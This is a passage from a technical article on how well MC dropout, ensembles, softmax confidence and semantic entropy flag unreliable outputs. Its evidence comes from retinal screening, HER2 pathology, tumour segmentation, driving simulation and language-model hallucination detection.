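Rescaling the spread cannot help if the spread does not vary with the error. In the one-number example, the exact posterior has the same spread for every measurement. At $n = 100$, its errors are typically much larger when the truth is 1.5, which violates the prior, than when it is 0.5. AUROC is still 0.5 because the spreads are all equal, and it stays at 0.5 when they are all multiplied by the same constant.

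MC dropout is somewhat useful for flagging unreliable outputs, whereas the exact posterior is useless for it. With the weight decay from Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, dropout's standard deviation is 0.3 times the fitted weight, and larger truths usually produce larger fitted weights. A case with a truth of 1.5 therefore has a larger dropout spread than a case with a truth of 0.5 about 72% of the time. But dropout's 95% intervals contain the truth only 12% of the time when it is 0.5 and almost never when it is 1.5. The exact posterior has much better coverage for typical truths.

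This is partly luck, because dropout's spread grows with the output and the errors in this example happen to grow with the true value too. If the errors did not grow, dropout would still flag the largest outputs, even though they would be no less reliable than the others. The example still refutes premise 4 as a general claim. A wrong prior can ruin both coverage and flagging, but either can fail without the other.

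Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) note in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* that Bayesian inference does not guarantee that a classifier's uncertainty will be low for correct predictions and high for wrong ones. They propose adding a penalty during training for confident errors and uncertain correct predictions. Rabanser and Papernot recommend uncertainty scores that use new information, such as the disagreement between separately trained networks. They also warn that even a perfect classifier will sometimes be wrong when an image does not contain enough information to determine its label.

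### Retinal screening

How well dropout orders errors in practice has to be tested by experiment. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 public data sets. It uses networks for detecting diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma or age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages central vision. The networks include a general image model, a model pretrained on retinal photographs, and a version trained with focal loss, which is meant to improve calibration.

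The simplest measure of uncertainty is softmax confidence, the probability that one ordinary run gives to the chosen class. For dropout, the researchers ran each photograph through the network 50 times and took the standard deviation of the probabilities. They also trained an ensemble of five classifiers and measured its uncertainty in four ways, including the spread of the five probabilities and the entropy of their average, which is highest when the average is 50%. They also ran 20 altered copies of each photograph through a single network and measured the spread of the probabilities. The table gives the error rate averaged over all shares of photographs answered.

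| Model and disease | Softmax confidence | Dropout spread | Ensemble entropy | Ensemble spread | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, AMD | 12.6% | 12.8% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 5.2% |
| General, diabetic retinopathy | 16.7% | 17.8% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 18.4% |
| General, glaucoma | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Retinal, AMD | 16.2% | 15.2% | 17.2% | 18.1% | 7.2% |
| Retinal, diabetic retinopathy | 15.3% | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
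| Retinal, glaucoma | 5.5% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Focal loss, AMD | 12.2% | 16.8% | 12.6% | 16.5% | 13.2% |
| Focal loss, diabetic retinopathy | 16.3% | 25.0% | 16.4% | 26.9% | 26.7% |
| Focal loss, glaucoma | 7.2% | 12.0% | 8.1% | 17.1% | 11.6% |

Dropout needed 50 runs and softmax confidence needs only one, yet dropout did better in just one of the nine rows. The ensemble's spread was worse than softmax confidence in every row, but its entropy usually came close to it. This suggests that the problem is using spread alone. A blurred photograph can lead every version of a network to give a probability of 50%. The spread is then zero, although the answer is no better than a coin toss. Spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, and it leaves out the ambiguity of the image itself.

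A short calculation explains why dropout and softmax confidence often give similar results. With two classes, the network turns a raw score into a probability $p$. If dropout makes the score vary slightly, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability varies with standard deviation of about

$$p(1-p)\,\sigma.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If $\sigma$ were the same for every image, dropout and softmax confidence would rank the images the same way. Focal loss seems to keep most probabilities near 0.5, where $p(1-p)$ hardly changes, so dropout's ranking depends mainly on $\sigma$. That is probably why dropout did so much worse in the last three rows.

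The practical value of flagging also varied greatly between diseases. If a clinic accepted at most 5% errors among the answered cases, it could use the general model to answer 44% of the glaucoma photographs with softmax confidence, 36% with dropout and 61% with the altered copies. For diabetic retinopathy, it could answer no more than 6% with any model or method.

Jebeli and colleagues kept the pretrained layers fixed and applied dropout only to the final layer, at a rate of 10%. The members of their ensemble also differed only in that layer. This is an important limit of the test, because dropout throughout a network might do better. The older *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) reported more favorable results for dropout. In its tests with a shift in disease severity, dropout and a deep ensemble were within 0.1 percentage points of each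 other in accuracy averaged over referral rates, and an ensemble of dropout networks did slightly better than either.

### Digital pathology and other medical images

In *Automated HER2 scoring with uncertainty quantification using lensfree holography and deep learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used dropout to reject doubtful readings of breast cancer tissue. HER2 is a protein whose level helps doctors choose a treatment, and pathologists score it as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. The researchers ran the network 256 times on each of 412 test samples, with a dropout rate of 70%. They combined the network's confidence and its consistency across runs into one figure, and used separate validation data to choose a rejection threshold for each HER2 score.

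Rejection raised accuracy from 80.8% to 84.9%. The reported rates imply the following counts.

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 24 | 24 |
| Answered | 55 | 309 |

The network misclassified half the rejected samples, compared with 19% of all samples, so the flag was informative. Rejecting 48 samples at random would have caught about nine errors. A perfect ordering would have caught 48 and raised accuracy to 91.5%, so the ordering used here achieved a little under 40% of that gain. The flag caught every 3+ sample that the network had read as 0, a mistake that could deny a patient an effective drug. The uncertainty figure includes ordinary confidence, so the result does not show how much dropout's spread contributed.

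The same flag would perform much worse on an easier task. It rejected 30.4% of wrong readings and 7.2% of right ones. At those rates, if a network made only 20 errors in 1,000 readings, the flag would reject about 6 wrong readings and 71 right ones, so about 12 out of 13 warnings a pathologist received would be false alarms.

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) compared their method, which combines five different pretrained models, with dropout and a deep ensemble, both built on a single pretrained model. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction. On prostate biopsy slides, their method was the best at separating right from wrong predictions, with a score equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.83, and had the fewest errors at every referral rate. On breast cancer slides, they chose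 a rejection threshold on validation data and applied it unchanged to test data. This fixed threshold carried over for the two versions of their method, but not for dropout or the deep ensemble.

Flagging may also help little when the outputs are already accurate. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), a network outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, and dropout selects 25% of the outputs for an expert to review. Setting those aside raised the overlap with the correct outline from 0.990 to 0.994, where 1 is perfect. Uncertainty was 1.8 times as high at the tumour's edge as inside it. That is plausible, since diseased tissue often fades into healthy tissue, but an uncertainty map that mostly highlights the edge of every tumour may not show which outlines are badly wrong.

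*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, the chest X-ray study that gave an AI agent dropout-based warnings, had a more encouraging result. Its classifier covers eight findings and was trained on 137,593 images. Dropout uncertainty tracked how well the classifier generalised as the researchers varied the size of the training set, and it flagged some errors the classifier made with high confidence. Softmax confidence by definition cannot flag confident errors, so even a measure with a worse overall ranking could usefully supplement it.

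### Warnings in a driving simulator

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested whether uncertainty could be used to predict when a car would crash or leave the road. They used a network that steers a simulated car from camera images, and added a dropout layer between each pair of its layers. More than 70 simulations produced over 250 failures, some caused by unfamiliar weather or darkness and others by faults the researchers had put into the network.

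The researchers recorded uncertainty during normal driving and set the alarm threshold from those values. This method only requires uncertainty to rise before a failure. The intervals need not be calibrated, because multiplying every spread by a constant multiplies the threshold by the same constant. Dropout and deep ensembles both warned of many failures several seconds ahead, and they outperformed two earlier methods, one based on reconstructing the camera image and the other on which parts of it the network attends to. Deep ensembles did best, detecting most failures without a false alarm, even with fairly few networks.

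These results are more favourable to dropout than the retinal ones, but the tasks differ. Ordinary steering networks output an angle and no probability, so they have no softmax confidence that could be used instead without extra computation. Snow and darkness also change the entire image, whereas a subtle lesion changes only a small part. The 2024 study covers lane keeping in one simulator, so it provides little evidence about the more complex systems in current robotaxis.

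### Unfamiliar inputs

Detecting unfamiliar inputs (out-of-distribution detection) is a different task from detecting errors, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Users often hope to use one uncertainty score for both tasks.

Dropout has done poorly at flagging unreliable outputs in controlled tests. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues found that Gaussian processes always gave high uncertainty on out-of-distribution data, while dropout and other Bayesian neural networks failed to do so on both a two-dimensional example and real data. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods on synthetic classification problems, including dropout and a neural network ensemble. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the deep learning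 methods consistently became more uncertain away from the training data.

A model can be well calibrated yet poor at flagging unreliable outputs, because calibration tests use mostly familiar cases. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that overall calibration measures are not sensitive to the few points in regions where training data are scarce. They also argue that calibration is the wrong goal there. After a single observation of one class, matching the observed frequency gives that class a probability of 100%, with no uncertainty. A flat prior gives two thirds, which is biased but much more sensible.

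*Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026), however, cites a 2022 study by Padarian and colleagues that estimated soil properties from light measurements. When the soils differed from those in the training data, dropout's intervals were much wider and more reliable than those from bootstrapping, which retrains the network on resampled data. Dropout's response therefore seems to depend on the kind of shift, as it did with the images of gravitational lenses.

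Softmax confidence and ensembles also get worse under a shift. Rabanser and Papernot found that ordering got further from perfect as they corrupted photographs more severely, and also when cancer slides came from a different hospital. Tchokponhoue and colleagues trained models on one collection of breast cancer slides and tested them on another. Their combination of five pretrained models separated right from wrong answers better than dropout or a deep ensemble, with a score again equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.83. This suggests that combining networks that have learned different things works better than dropout, whose versions share nearly all their weights.

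### From tests to actual use

The pathology and retinal studies used stored images with known answers, and the driving study used a simulator. Such tests count the errors a machine passes on, but they do not measure how many of those errors a doctor would correct or how long doctors would keep taking false alarms seriously.

Automated retinal screening exists outside research. Jebeli and colleagues list several systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, including IDx-DR and EyeArt for diabetic retinopathy, and a system from Verily in India that has the European CE mark. They do not say how these systems measure uncertainty, so regulatory clearance does not show whether doctors rely on MC dropout. *RetinaGuard* (2026), which studies when to refer retinal cases to a specialist, names dropout and deep ensembles as common ways to estimate uncertainty, but adds that softmax confidence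 remains a strong detector of failures.

A clearer example of dropout in use is the public galaxy catalogue by Sarkar and colleagues, which relies on dropout networks and provides uncertainties that astronomers can use in their own research. But its makers used the range of the training data, rather than the spread of dropout's predictions, to screen out galaxies the networks could not handle.

### Large language models

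MC dropout is a poor fit for most large language models, because their developers usually train them without dropout. A model trained only once on each piece of text is unlikely to overfit, so it has little need for dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) write in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that older models such as BERT and GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 10%, while the developers of newer open models such as LLaMA report none.

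The three researchers also tested whether leaving out dropout was a good decision. They trained BERT and two sizes of the Pythia model with and without dropout. The models trained without it were better at predicting text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also hurt performance. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the result is consistent with how developers already train much larger models, without dropout.

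If an engineer switched off units at random in a model trained without dropout, its answers would vary, but Gal and Ghahramani's derivation would not apply, because training never minimised the dropout loss. The variation would mostly show the effect of a disruption that was absent from training. *Mathematical Analysis of Hallucination Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) still proposes MC dropout for language models and gives the usual formula for the variance. The method is better suited to models fine-tuned with dropout, as Liu and colleagues did for question answering, making several passes over the data.

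Language models have another source of randomness, because they normally choose each word by drawing from a probability distribution. The simplest measure of uncertainty is the entropy of that distribution, which requires only one answer. It can be misleading, since a model may hesitate between two phrasings of the same fact. Semantic entropy measures disagreement about meaning instead. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, describes the steps:

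1. Ask the model the same question $K$ times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a separate language model.
3. Let $p_k$ be the share of answers in group $k$, and compute $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$.

Semantic entropy is 0.33 if nine answers out of ten have the same meaning, and 1.09 if the ten split four, three and three between three meanings. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it instead of counting answers equally. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy always requires several answers, so it takes more computation than word-level entropy.

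Semantic entropy does not approximate a posterior over weights, since all the answers come from the same network. Theorems about wrong priors and credible sets therefore do not apply to it. But it can fail in a similar way. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for ten identical correct answers, so rescaling it would not separate the two cases.

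Researchers have proposed replacements for semantic entropy that use more information. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by meaning and also uses the model's raw scores. Turning these scores into probabilities keeps only the differences between them and discards their overall level, which may indicate how familiar the question is. The method detected false answers significantly better than semantic entropy on several benchmarks. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) addresses longer answers, for which strict grouping works less well because two answers can agree on most points and differ on one. It measures how similar each pair of answers is, and reports better results than semantic entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation.
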